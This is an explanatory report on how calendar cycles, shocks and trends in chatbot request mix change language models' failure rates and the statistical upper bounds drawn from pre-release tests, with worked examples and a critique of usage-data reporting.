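# Seasonal and event-driven cycles in language model traffic, and what they mean for failure-rate bounds

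## What traffic cycles are and how failure rates are bounded

The mix of requests people send to AI chatbots changes with the calendar. Requests about office work drop on Saturdays, students send more requests before exams, and questions about voting cluster around elections. Before developers release the language model behind a chatbot, they test it on a sample of requests, partly to estimate how often it will give unacceptable answers, such as a wrong polling date or encouragement to self-harm. That sample has its own mix of topics. In a week when people ask about other things, the model can fail more or less often than the test suggested, even though the model hasn't changed.

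### Cycles, shocks and trends

A *cycle* is a change in what people ask that recurs on a known schedule, set by the hour, weekday, school term, tax deadline or fixed election date. Short cycles are easy to see if a company samples its logs often enough. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the chatbot Claude, began sampling conversations daily for the June edition of its Economic Index, a recurring study of how people use Claude. Personal matters made up around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% on weekends. Recipe requests were 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average, and requests for sleep advice peaked at about 5 a.m. On April 14, the day before the US tax filing deadline, tax topics surged to eight times their average daily level in May, then dropped sharply on April 16. May is a quiet month for tax topics because it comes just after the deadline, so the increase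 would probably be smaller relative to the average for the year.

Elections with fixed dates also produce a traffic cycle, though a slow one. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), published three weeks before the vote, reports that 0.51% of US conversations on Claude's consumer app in a one-week sample were about elections or voting. On Election Day the share was above 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). That is about a tenfold increase, while the share for politics in the broad sense less than doubled, from 5.75% to about 10%. The size of a cycle therefore depends on how finely the analyst divides the topics.

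Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *It's About Time*, analyzed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from January to September 2025 and found that health was the leading topic on phones in every hour and every month. The share of requests about health could still have risen and fallen while its rank stayed the same.

A *shock* is a change that can't be predicted from a calendar, such as an earthquake, the outbreak of a war or the death of a public figure. Months before an election, a developer knows the date and can guess most of the questions, so they can write test prompts for them. Before an earthquake, the developer knows neither the date nor the facts that people will ask about. A scheduled event can also include a shock, such as a disputed election result.

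A *trend* is a lasting change in who uses chatbots and what they use them for. Anthropic reported that Claude's early adopters were highly technical, while its most recent users bring tasks that pay less in the labor market. Because a trend does not reverse, it makes last year's logs a poorer guide to this year's traffic, even for the same calendar week.

Cycles and trends are hard to tell apart in a short record. Anthropic (2026) found in its March Economic Index report that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Some of the fall in coursework was seasonal, because students in some countries were on winter break during the February sample. But new sign-ups had also brought in more casual users from about February. Two snapshots are not enough to tell how much each cause contributed, which would take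 data from the same weeks in at least two years. Until June 2026, each Economic Index report also drew on a seven-day sample, which can show weekend changes but is too short to show changes over a school term.

### Volume and traffic mix

Much of the evidence on cycles concerns *volume*, the number of requests in a period. *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (2026) reports that use of Syntea, a learning assistant for university students, peaks around 11 in the morning and is highest on Tuesdays and lowest on Sundays. In *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025), computer science students asked more questions as midterm and final exams approached and fewer during the fall break.

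The *traffic mix* is each topic's share of all requests during a given period. It can change while total volume stays flat, and it stays the same if requests on every topic double.

Only the mix bears directly on how often a model fails. Let the *topic failure rate* be the fraction of requests on one topic that the model answers in an unacceptable way. The *overall failure rate*, the fraction of all requests that fail, is then the average of the topic failure rates with the traffic mix as weights:

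$$R = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_K f_K$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of requests on topic $k$, $f_k$ is the failure rate on that topic, and the shares add up to 1. The number of requests appears nowhere in the formula. It matters for the count of failures, which is volume multiplied by the overall failure rate; *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this product to turn measured failure probabilities into expected incidents. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a Tuesday with two million requests produces about 20 failures and a Sunday with one million produces about 10. The people who handle complaints have a harder Tuesday, but each user runs the same risk on both days. (If a provider coped with heavy load by switching to a weaker model, the risk would rise, but it would do so through the topic failure rates.)

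Under the formula, the overall failure rate can change between periods in two ways. In a *mix shift*, the topics' shares of traffic change while each topic's failure rate stays the same. This changes the overall rate only if some topics fail more often than others. If the model failed equally often on recipes and on ballots, a shift in traffic from one to the other would leave the overall rate unchanged.

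In a *within-topic change*, a topic's failure rate changes because the requests or the relevant facts have changed. For example, people ask how to register before an election and who won afterwards, and a model that handles the first question well may do badly on the second. Similarly, if the authorities extend a filing deadline, an answer that was correct becomes wrong. Whether a change counts as a mix shift or a within-topic change depends partly on how topics are defined. An analyst who splits "elections" into "registration" and "results" will see a mix shift, while a colleague who uses one broad topic will see its failure rate rise. Analysts can account for a mix shift by applying the new topic shares to old test results, but they need new test prompts for a within-topic change.

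### From a finite test to an upper bound

Although no test can show that a failure rate is zero, a test can support an *upper bound*, a value that the true rate lies below with stated confidence, usually 95%.

The simplest case is a test in which nothing goes wrong. Suppose the true failure rate is $p$ and the tester draws $n$ prompts independently of one another. Each prompt passes with probability $1-p$, so all of them pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. A high failure rate would make a clean result very unlikely. The upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would have a probability of exactly 5%:

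$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -2.996$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, and therefore

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If n prompts produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, or about 1 in 100 for 300 prompts and 1 in 100,000 for 300,000. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, so the bound for 300,000 prompts is about 1.5 in 100,000.

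Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it came to AI from medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. They recommended it for samples of more than 30 patients, where the approximation is good. They also warned that a complication that has not occurred in a series can still occur, and the same applies to chatbot failures.

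The 95% confidence level means that if the true failure rate were higher than the bound, a test of this size would find no failures less than 5% of the time. The bound is not an estimate of the failure rate, which may be far lower. A test of 300 prompts with no failures gives the same weak bound for an excellent model as for a mediocre one.

When some prompts do fail, the tester uses the exact binomial bound, also known as the Clopper–Pearson bound. After $x$ failures in $n$ prompts, the upper bound is the failure rate $p$ at which the probability of $x$ or fewer failures would be 5%. For a test of 300,000 prompts, the bounds are as follows.

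| Failures in the test | Observed rate per 100,000 | 95% upper bound per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 5.7 |

A single failure raises the bound by more than half. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-sided Clopper–Pearson method to harmful outputs, splitting the 5% between an upper and a lower limit. After a test with no failures, this gives an upper bound of about 3.7/n instead of 3/n. The paper also bounds a narrower quantity than the overall failure rate: the chance that a model produces a harmful reply to one fixed prompt over many repeated tries. The only randomness is in the model's replies, so the traffic mix doesn't affect the result. A bound on the overall failure rate must also account for the choice of prompt.

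*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OpenAI models misbehaved in ChatGPT conversations, using another model as the grader. For GPT-5.4, the grader flagged disallowed self-harm content in 3.7 of every 100,000 replies, violent content in 13.7 and sexual content in 110.2. The researchers point out that a simulation of 1 million conversations would be unlikely to include a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million. By the rule of three, bounding the rate at that level would take 30 million prompts with no failures.

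### The mix behind the bound

The derivation assumed that the prompts were independent and that each had the same probability $p$ of failing as a request from the traffic the claim covers. A thousand light rewordings of one question therefore do not count as a thousand prompts. For a chatbot with many topics, the second assumption requires that the test prompts have the same mix of topics as that traffic, and that the failure rate for each topic has not changed since the test. A clean test on prompts from July supports a bound for traffic like July's, but the calculation does not show whether the traffic has changed since then.

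Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, bound the probability that the next request will reveal a kind of failure not yet found in testing. Their method lets a developer check the bound after every prompt and stop when it is low enough, which the 3/n rule does not allow in general. The basic version draws every test input from one fixed distribution, which must match the distribution of requests after release. They acknowledge that the tasks people bring may change over time, and they offer a correction for a test whose mix differs from the target. It weights each newly found kind of failure by the probability of the request in the target traffic divided by its probability in the test. If election questions make up 0.5% of the test and 5% of the traffic on Election Day, each new kind of failure found on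 an election question counts ten times.

The correction works only if the developer knows the ratio and can bound it. Last year's logs may give a fair estimate for a tax deadline, but nobody knows the ratio for a shock in advance. If a topic is missing from the test, its ratio isn't finite, and no weighting can correct for its absence.

Williams and colleagues face the same problem with real traffic. To predict a new model's failure rates after release, they have it write the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations and count the failures. World events and seasons change what people ask, so they describe their forecasts as "conditional on the sampled traffic distribution". A long sampling window covers more seasons, while recent weeks are closer to what the model will face first. They chose the long window and later suspected that the short one would have been better. For the typical category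 of misbehavior, rates varied more while one model was deployed than from one model to the next. Some of that variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions rather than from users. They checked the GPT-5.4 forecast against only the second and third weeks after release, which is too short a period to include most of the cycles in a year.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests in which an AI agent never completes a dangerous step. It calls the premise that such a record carries over to real use the "transport assumption", which the test itself does not check. For seasonal traffic, the assumption is that the weeks after the test resemble the sample.

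### One bound for the year or one for each period

A developer can state more exactly which traffic a bound covers. An *annual bound* is an upper bound on the failure rate averaged over all requests in a year. Busy weeks affect this average more than quiet ones because they contain more requests. A *period bound* is an upper bound on the failure rate in one named period, such as exam season or election week.

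A bound on the annual failure rate only loosely limits the rate in any single week. If a week carries one fifty-second of the year's requests, its failure rate could be up to 52 times the annual bound without breaking it, provided the model made no mistakes in the other 51 weeks. That extreme is unlikely, but someone who uses a chatbot only to find out where to vote is exposed to the failure rate of election week, and low rates in other weeks don't help them. However, if the failure rate stays below some value in every period, the average for the year does too.

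Bounding the failure rate separately for each period takes more data, since each bound needs its own evidence. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, describes a similar trade-off when the rule of three is applied to subgroups of patients, such as age or gender groups. The $n$ in the formula is then the size of the subgroup, so the bound is looser. Similarly, 300,000 prompts without a failure, spread evenly over 52 weeks, would support a bound of only about 1 in 1,900 for each week taken alone. Whether separate bounds are worth the extra data depends on how much the traffic mix shifts over a year, and on how much failure rates differ between topics or change within them.

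## How a change in the mix of requests moves the failure rate

Take a chatbot whose requests fall into two groups. On one sensitive topic, say elections, the model fails 1 time in 1,000. On everything else it fails 1 time in 100,000. On an ordinary day the sensitive topic makes up 0.5% of requests, so the overall failure rate per 100,000 requests is

$$0.005 \times 100 + 0.995 \times 1 \approx 1.5$$

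For one day the topic's share then rises to 5%, about the increase that Anthropic reported for election questions on Election Day 2026. The overall rate becomes

$$0.05 \times 100 + 0.95 \times 1 \approx 6.0$$

The model's overall failure rate has quadrupled, although it is no worse at either kind of request. At a million requests a day, failures rise from about 15 to about 60 a day. Requests on the sensitive topic account for 5 of the original 15 failures and 50 of the 60.

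One unusual day hardly changes the annual average failure rate. If all 365 days have the same volume, it raises the average from 1.495 to 1.507 failures per 100,000 requests, an increase of 0.8%. If that day has twice the normal volume, the increase is 1.6%. At normal volume, it would take 42 such days to push the annual average above 2. A claim that the model fails fewer than 2 times per 100,000 requests is therefore true for the year even though it is false for the unusual day.

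Each election question has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure on both days, but the number of people who ask one changes. All year round, someone who uses the chatbot only for election questions faces a failure rate 67 times the ordinary overall rate. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, points out that this applies to software in general, because two people who use the same program for different things can have different chances of meeting a failure.

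### Separating a mix shift from a within-topic change

In practice the mix and the topic failure rates often change together. Write $w_k$ and $f_k$ for the share and failure rate of topic $k$ in the first period, and $w'_k$ and $f'_k$ for the same quantities in the second. The change in the overall rate then splits exactly into two sums:

$$R' - R = \sum_k (w'_k - w_k)\,\frac{f_k + f'_k}{2} \;+\; \sum_k (f'_k - f_k)\,\frac{w_k + w'_k}{2}$$

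The first sum is the mix-shift part, which adds up each topic's change in share times its average failure rate over the two periods. The second is the within-topic part, which adds up each topic's change in failure rate times its average share. Multiplying out the brackets confirms the formula, since the cross terms cancel and leave $w'_k f'_k - w_k f_k$ for each topic.

Demographers call this a Kitagawa decomposition and use it to work out how much of a rise in a country's death rate comes from people of a given age dying more often, and how much from the population getting older. Vaupel and Canudas-Romo, in *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components*, apply a related formula to changes over time in the death rates of Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands.

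Suppose that on the busy day the failure rate for election questions also doubles, to 2 in 1,000, because people are asking about results that aren't in the model's training data. The overall rate is then 10.95 per 100,000, about 9.5 more than on the ordinary day. By the formula, the mix shift accounts for 6.7 of that increase and the within-topic change for 2.75.

Using averages of the two periods is a convention, and it hides the interaction between the two changes. If only the mix had changed, the overall rate would have risen by 4.5. If only the failure rate on elections had changed, it would have risen by 0.5. The remaining 4.5 of the increase is the interaction, which arises because the additional election questions also fail at the higher rate. The averaged formula splits it equally between the two parts. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* favors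 a split with no interaction term because it is easier to interpret.

For a developer, though, it is useful to see the interaction separately. Applying the busy day's shares to old test results predicts a failure rate of 6.0, which is 5.0 below the actual rate. Under the averaged split, the mix shift accounts for 71% of the increase, but the old test results can account for only 47% of the increase.

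### How far a mix shift can move the rate

If the topic failure rates stay fixed, there is a simple limit on how much the overall rate can grow. For each topic, divide the new share by the old share, and let $M$ be the largest of these ratios. No topic's new share is more than $M$ times its old one, and failure rates can't be negative, so

$$R' = \sum_k w'_k f_k \;\le\; \sum_k M\, w_k f_k = M R$$

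In the one-day example, the ratio is 10 for elections and about 0.95 for everything else, so the overall rate could not have grown more than tenfold. It grew only fourfold because two thirds of the failures on an ordinary day came from other topics. It would have grown tenfold only if every failure had come from election requests.

A developer can compute $M$ from the shares alone, without knowing how often the model fails on any topic. The limit also applies to upper bounds. If a test on ordinary traffic shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 2 per 100,000, then the rate on the busy day is below 20 per 100,000 with the same confidence, provided the topic failure rates haven't changed.

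A developer who knows each topic's failure rate can calculate the actual change instead of using this limit. When one topic grows and the rest shrink in proportion, the overall failure rate changes by the topic's gain in share times the difference between its failure rate and that of the other requests. In this example, the change is 0.045 × 99, or about 4.5 failures per 100,000 requests.

### Topics drawn too coarsely

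The limit assumes each topic has the same failure rate in both periods. A broad topic can violate this assumption even when the model answers as well as before. For example, the developer's logs might have a single politics category that contains both election questions and other political requests.

| Requests | Share, ordinary day | Failures per 100,000 | Share, busy day | Failures per 100,000 |
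|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 0.5% | 100 | 5% | 100 |
| Other politics | 5% | 1 | 5% | 1 |
| All politics | 5.5% | 10 | 10% | 50.5 |
| Everything else | 94.5% | 1 | 90% | 1 |

The true overall failure rate is 6.0 per 100,000, as before. The failure rate for politics has risen fivefold because half of political requests are now about elections, compared with one in eleven on an ordinary day. From the logs, however, the developer would see a 1.8-fold increase in the share of politics and conclude that the overall rate is at most 2.7. Applying the new shares to the old failure rates gives 1.9, which seems to confirm the claim of "below 2".

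Narrower topics fix this problem but loosen the limit. The growth ratio of a broad topic is an average of the ratios of its parts, so splitting it can raise the largest ratio but never lower it. If the developer keeps splitting, some topic, such as a ballot measure that nobody had asked about before, will eventually have an old share of zero. Its ratio will be infinite, so there will be no limit.

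People can ask the same question in many ways, even on a narrow topic. Zhao cites an experiment in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 model, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. Zhao points out that this doesn't show how often formatting causes failures in ordinary use, which depends on the formats people choose. But if people who ask about polling places on Election Day write differently from those who ask in March, the failure rate could change even though the question looks identical in the logs.

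### When a large topic shrinks

School holidays have nearly the opposite effect from an election. Suppose coursework makes up 10% of messages in term time, and the number of coursework messages falls by 60% when the holidays begin. Of every 100 messages, the 10 about coursework drop to 4 and the other 90 remain, leaving 94. Every other topic's share is multiplied by 100/94, an increase of about 6%.

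If each topic's failure rate stays fixed, the overall rate therefore can't rise by more than about 6%, however badly the model does on the remaining topics. In the election example, assuming coursework requests fail 1 time in 100,000, the sensitive topic's share would go from 0.5% to 0.53% and the overall rate from 1.50 to 1.53 per 100,000. Even if students stopped using the chatbot, the other shares would rise by only 11%.

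An increase in election questions from 1 request in 200 to 1 in 20 affects the failure rate far more than the loss of most coursework requests, because the topic starts small, so its share can multiply, and because the model does badly on it. The loss of coursework would probably stand out more on a chart of message volume.

The limit is looser when students come back, because coursework's share of requests rises from 4.3% to 10%, a ratio of 2.35. The overall failure rate would grow by nearly that much only if most failures came from coursework, which depends on what the test counts as a failure. Algebra mistakes could account for most failures on a test of accuracy and not count on a test for harmful content.

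The result also depends on the product. If 80% of a chatbot's messages were about coursework, the same 2.5-fold fall in those messages would cut the total from 100 to 52, and every other topic's share would nearly double.

### Operational profiles

Software engineers faced the same problem decades before chatbots. John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, defined a program's operational profile as "a quantitative characterization of how a system will be used" in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (1993). In practice, the profile lists the things the software does and the probability of each. A chatbot's traffic mix is an operational profile whose entries are topics.

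Musa's main advice was to test each function in proportion to its use, with adjustments for critical functions. In his example of a call-forwarding service, from StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, processing fax calls made up 17% of use, so it received 85 of the 500 test cases. He thought engineers could usually estimate these frequencies from an earlier release, a similar product or the business plan, and that a usage profile with errors was far better than none. This advice is reasonable for software with steady use, but in the one-day example, a profile that is exactly right on 364 days understates the failure rate on the remaining day by a factor of four.

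Testing software in proportion to use is better for estimating how often it fails than for finding faults. Zhao illustrates the difference with a study of nine IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years. Fixing 100 of those faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. But these intervals depend on how people use the software. A fault that only one kind of request can trigger will appear ten times as often on a day with ten times as many of those requests.

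*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies operational profiles to chatbots, weighting a model's results on each kind of task by how often people request it. In its tests, GPT-4o got 90.9% of yes/no reading questions right but only 55.2% of multiple-choice questions from high school reading exams. GPT-4o would fail 13% of the time if nine in ten requests were yes/no questions and the rest were multiple-choice, but 41% of the time if those proportions were reversed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0%, so the same change would raise its failure rate only from 11% to 15%. Two models can therefore do almost equally well on the most common requests but differ greatly in how much a change in the mix affects them. These mixes are hypothetical. The paper contains no usage data and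 sets its weights by the sizes of the test datasets.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define reliability as the chance of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. In the election example, the chance of completing 10,000 requests without a failure is 86% on an ordinary day and 55% on the busy day. Both figures assume that failures are independent. But on Election Day many people will ask the same question about polling hours, and a model that gets it wrong once is likely to get it wrong repeatedly. This clustering doesn't change the expected number of failures, but it makes the actual number harder to predict.

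### A bound for traffic that differs from the test

Nuclear power stations use software to shut down a reactor when something goes wrong, and regulators want evidence that it will work. Before the Sizewell B station in England opened, testers ran its protection system through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim that it would fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000. The standard calculation requires each type of emergency to be as common in the test as it will be in operation. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, worked out what a tester can claim when the proportions differ.

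In terms of chatbots, they assume that every request belongs to exactly one topic, that the test prompts are independent, that the tester recognizes every failure, and that none occurred. The failure rate on each topic must also be the same in the test as in use. Let $n_k$ be the number of test prompts on topic $k$. If the true topic failure rates are $f_1, \dots, f_K$, the probability of a test with no failures is

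$$(1-f_1)^{n_1} (1-f_2)^{n_2} \cdots (1-f_K)^{n_K}$$

As with the rule of three, a clean test rules out any combination of failure rates that would make this probability less than 5%. The upper bound is the highest overall failure rate, under the new traffic mix, among the combinations that remain. To find it, Bishop and Povyakalo replace each $(1-f_k)^{n_k}$ with $e^{-n_k f_k}$, which is never smaller, so the resulting bound can only be too high. Taking logarithms turns the 5% condition into

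$$n_1 f_1 + n_2 f_2 + \dots + n_K f_K \le \ln 20 \approx 3$$

This works like a fixed budget of possible failures. The worst case puts the whole budget on the topic with the fewest test prompts relative to its new share, and sets the failure rate on every other topic to zero. The 95% upper bound is therefore

$$R' \le 3 \times \max_k \frac{w'_k}{n_k}$$

If the test has the same mix as the new traffic, $w'_k/n_k$ equals $1/n$ for every topic and the formula reduces to the rule of three. Otherwise, the bound is multiplied by the largest ratio of new share to tested share, the same $M$ as before.

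Suppose a better model than the one in the election example passes 300,000 prompts with no failures, and 1,500 of them (0.5%) are about elections. The bound on its failure rate is 1 in 100,000 for ordinary traffic, but 1 in 10,000 for a day with 5% election questions. The bound is higher that day because passing 1,500 election prompts shows only that the failure rate on elections is below about 1 in 500 (3/1,500), and 5% of 1 in 500 is 1 in 10,000. Bishop and Povyakalo also describe this as a reduction in the number of relevant tests. Only 30,000 of the prompts count towards the bound for that day: all 1,500 on elections, and 28,500 of the others to match the new mix.

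The failure-rate bound can rise sharply when a rare topic becomes more common. In a worked example from the paper, 3,000 tests cover five types of demand, one of which gets only 6 tests. If the types occur in use in the same proportions as in the tests, the bound is 1 in 1,000. If the rare type's share rises from 0.2% to 10.2%, the bound becomes 51 in 1,000. That figure uses an exponential approximation, which is inaccurate for so few tests, and an exact calculation gives 40 in 1,000.

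The remedy is to add tests for the kinds of request that have few. In the election example, running another 13,500 election prompts without a failure would keep the bound at 1 in 100,000 on both kinds of day and make the test 4.5% larger.

Averaging the ratios instead of taking their maximum can give a bound that is far too low. An earlier formula by Wolfgang Ehrenberger averages the ratios $w'_k/n_k$, using the new shares as weights. For the five-type example, it gives a bound of about 6 in 1,000, while the exact bound is 40 in 1,000. (Bishop and Povyakalo print 2.07 in 1,000, apparently because they left out the factor of 3.) The average is too low because it does not allow for the possibility that the software's failures are in the rare type.

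Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, also used an average, weighted by the length of each section of a program's code. He justified this by assuming that every line was equally likely to contain a fault. That assumption has no obvious equivalent for a language model, whose failures may be concentrated in a few topics. Like an annual bound, Bishop's should hold over long periods, but changes in use can push the failure rate above it for a while.

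To use Bishop and Povyakalo's formula, the tester must know each topic's new share of requests, or at least a maximum for it. Suppose any topic might reach 10% of a day's requests and nobody knows which one will. To support a bound of 1 in 100,000 on every such day, the tester would need to run 30,000 prompts on each topic without a failure. With 50 topics that is 1.5 million prompts, five times as many as for a mix that never changes.

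## What usage records show about school terms, weekdays and holidays

To apply a test to exam season or the summer holidays, a developer needs each topic's share of requests in that period. The company that runs a chatbot can count these in its logs. Outsiders can only count visits to its website or searches for its name, which measure only volume. Most press coverage of the school cycle has relied on outside counts, and one widely repeated set of figures did not come from a chatbot.

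### The drop on OpenRouter in June 2025

In August 2025 Futurism reported that ChatGPT use had fallen steeply when US schools closed for the summer. The figures came from OpenRouter, a service that gives its 2.5 million users access to models from many companies and counts the tokens (pieces of text about four English characters long) they process. OpenAI's models averaged 79.6 billion tokens a day in May 2025 and 36.7 billion in June, a fall of 54%. The May peak was 97.4 billion, on May 27. *ChatGPT use is picking up again* (Giles, 2025) reports that the daily count stayed low through July. On September 18 it reached 78.3 billion, which TechRadar's *ChatGPT registers huge surge in traffic as schools (and classes) resume* (2025) described as a record, although it was below May's average.

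All three articles mistakenly treat these tokens as ChatGPT traffic. ChatGPT conversations take place on OpenAI's own website and apps and never pass through OpenRouter. OpenRouter handles API calls, which are requests that software sends to a model, and its typical customers are programmers and app makers. Some of those apps may serve students, so the school calendar could have had some effect, but the token count doesn't show who sent the requests or why.

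Several other things could have halved the count. A popular app might have switched from an OpenAI model to a rival's, or a free trial might have ended. A single API call can include a whole document or a large part of a program's code, so a few heavy users can account for a large share of the tokens. According to TechRadar's headline, the rise in September came from one model, GPT-4.1 mini, which suggests that app makers' choices mattered. Data on other companies' models on OpenRouter could help test these explanations. Use of those models should also have fallen in June if students had stopped working, but should have risen if apps had switched supplier.

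Futurism also noted that the count dipped on weekends. But programmers and office workers take weekends off too, so the dips fit business software at least as well as homework.

The fall is also too large for school holidays to explain. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) classified about 1.1 million ChatGPT messages from May 2024 to July 2025. Tutoring and teaching made up 10.2% of them, and that share rose and fell with the school year. Losing all of those messages in June would have cut traffic by about a tenth. Schoolwork's full share was larger, because students also ask ChatGPT to edit their essays, which the study counts as writing. Even so, traffic would have had to lose more than five times as many messages as tutoring supplied to fall by 54%.

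### Visits to ChatGPT since 2023

The idea of a summer slump is older than the OpenRouter figures. Similarweb, which estimates website traffic, found that visits to ChatGPT fell by 9.7% in June 2023, the first fall since its launch. Similarweb's *ChatGPT Traffic Declines for Second Month. Will Back-To-School Make It Surge Again?* (2023) reports a second fall of 9.6% in July. The company suggested school holidays as one possible explanation and left open whether the dip would recur.

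François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, was more certain. On Twitter, he blamed the fall on summer vacation, pointing out that Google searches for ChatGPT had declined while searches for the video game Minecraft had risen (Pastis, 2023, *ChatGPT suddenly 'isn't booming anymore,' Google A.I. researcher says*). He told Pastis by email that ChatGPT's growth was also stalling. He reasoned that a new product's rapid spread normally hides any seasonal pattern, so a visible summer dip meant the spread had slowed. On this view, the holidays and the slowdown both contributed, and we can't tell from the size of the dip alone how much each did.

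Similarweb's data partly support the idea that school holidays caused the fall in ChatGPT traffic in summer 2023. The share of users aged 18 to 24 dropped over the summer, particularly in the US, as one would expect if students had left. But traffic did not recover that autumn, as it should have if the holidays had caused the whole fall, and it did not pass its May 2023 peak of 1.8 billion visits until May 2024 (Similarweb, 2024). For June 2024, when a seasonal dip should have returned, Similarweb projected a record 2.9 billion visits, 15.6% more than in May. In 2025, it reported roughly flat visits from May to July, with a small decrease in June. OpenAI's tokens on OpenRouter fell by half that same month.

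Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, reports in *The crawl-to-click gap* that overall internet traffic dips in the northern summer and that August and September are often the quietest months. This contradicts Chollet, who also said that internet use isn't seasonal. Visits to any website may therefore fall in summer whether or not students use it.

*Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance* (2026) estimates how much ChatGPT use in each part of the US was for school. It divides average activity in term time (January to April, and September 15 to December 19) by average activity in summer (June 16 to August 15). Activity is either visits to ChatGPT, from Similarweb data, or Google searches for "chatgpt". Google reports searches as a fraction of all searches in a region, so a general summer lull in web use shouldn't affect the search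 measure. In 2023 and 2024, activity in term time was more than 50% above the summer level. Activity also dipped markedly in December, when students and workers are both on holiday. In 2025, the summer drop disappeared from both searches and visits, and data on app use showed no summer decline either.

A 50% gap in 2024 is compatible with a record June because the record was for worldwide visits, and the paper's term-time average includes the autumn, when ChatGPT had more users than in June. According to the paper, growth makes its estimate slightly too low, because more of the term-time weeks come before the summer than after it. That is right for steady growth, but a sudden jump in September would make the estimate too high. For example, if activity were 100 until the end of the summer and 200 from mid-September, with no school effect, the term-time average would be about 143, a gap of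 43% relative to the summer. The gap is still a reasonable way to compare states, since any nationwide jump affects them all, but it is a less reliable measure of how much students contribute to traffic.

### Flat visits can hide a changing mix

According to the paper, students probably didn't stop using ChatGPT in 2025, and growth in personal use may have hidden the school cycle. As evidence, it cites Chatterji and colleagues, who found that work-related messages fell from 47% to 27% of the total, and it counts schoolwork as work. That is probably a misreading, because the classifier's instructions, which OpenAI has published, are to judge whether a message is likely to be part of "work/employment". A homework question would normally count as unrelated to work. The explanation is still plausible. Suppose coursework messages fall by 60% every summer, and only the other messages, which have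 no seasonal pattern, grow eightfold between an early year and a later one. The summer drop would then be a smaller share of total traffic in the later year.

| Messages (any unit) | Early, term | Early, summer | Later, term | Later, summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coursework | 50 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Everything else | 40 | 40 | 320 | 320 |
| Total | 90 | 60 | 370 | 340 |
| Coursework's share | 56% | 33% | 14% | 6% |

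Total traffic in term time is 50% above the summer level in the early year but only 9% above it in the later year, although students behave identically in both. Noise or growth during the year could easily hide a 9% gap.

The traffic mix still changes a great deal when term starts. Coursework's share rises by a factor of 2.3 in the later year, compared with 1.7 in the early year. Because the largest growth ratio limits how far the overall failure rate can rise, the return to school could raise that rate by more in the later year. Visit counts would look almost flat, so a developer who relied on them in 2025 would have concluded that the school cycle no longer needed attention. At the start of summer, the possible rise is larger in the early year, when every other topic's share grows by a factor of 1.5, compared with only 1.09 in the later year.

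Visit counts from 2026 are even harder to interpret because users have been moving between chatbots. According to Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026), ChatGPT received about 76% of all visits to generative AI websites in June 2025 and roughly 53% in May 2026. ChatGPT's visit counts can fall because students are on holiday or because they have switched to Gemini, Google's chatbot, in the middle of term. ChatGPT's visits fell by 5.59% in December 2025 and rebounded in January, as Fortune (2026) reported from Similarweb data. Christmas may not explain the December fall, since visits had already fallen in November and Gemini gained 28.38% in December.

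### Coursework in OpenAI's logs

Providers can count messages directly. According to OpenAI's back-to-school report *Learning Never Stops* (2026), ChatGPT users in the United States send more than 460 million messages a week about classwork and homework at the peak of the school year, and more than 180 million a week during the summer. That is a fall of about 61%, in a period when visits to ChatGPT no longer showed a clear summer slump.

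These are counts of messages, so they can't be turned into shares without the total number of US messages in the same weeks. But if total US traffic is at least as high in term time as in summer, coursework's share in term time is at most 460/180, or about 2.6, times its summer share. If no other topic's share grows by a larger factor and each topic's failure rate stays fixed, a bound from a test on summer traffic would need to be multiplied by at most 2.6 to hold in term time. Both counts are rounded minimums, so the true ratio could be a little higher or lower.

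The assumption of fixed failure rates is questionable here, because people who study in July may ask different things from a student with an essay due the next morning. They may be retaking a course, preparing for the next one or learning for pleasure. OpenAI says its analysis does not establish how often people were practicing and how often they just wanted quick answers. A developer therefore can't assume that the 180 million summer messages contain the same mix of requests as the 460 million.

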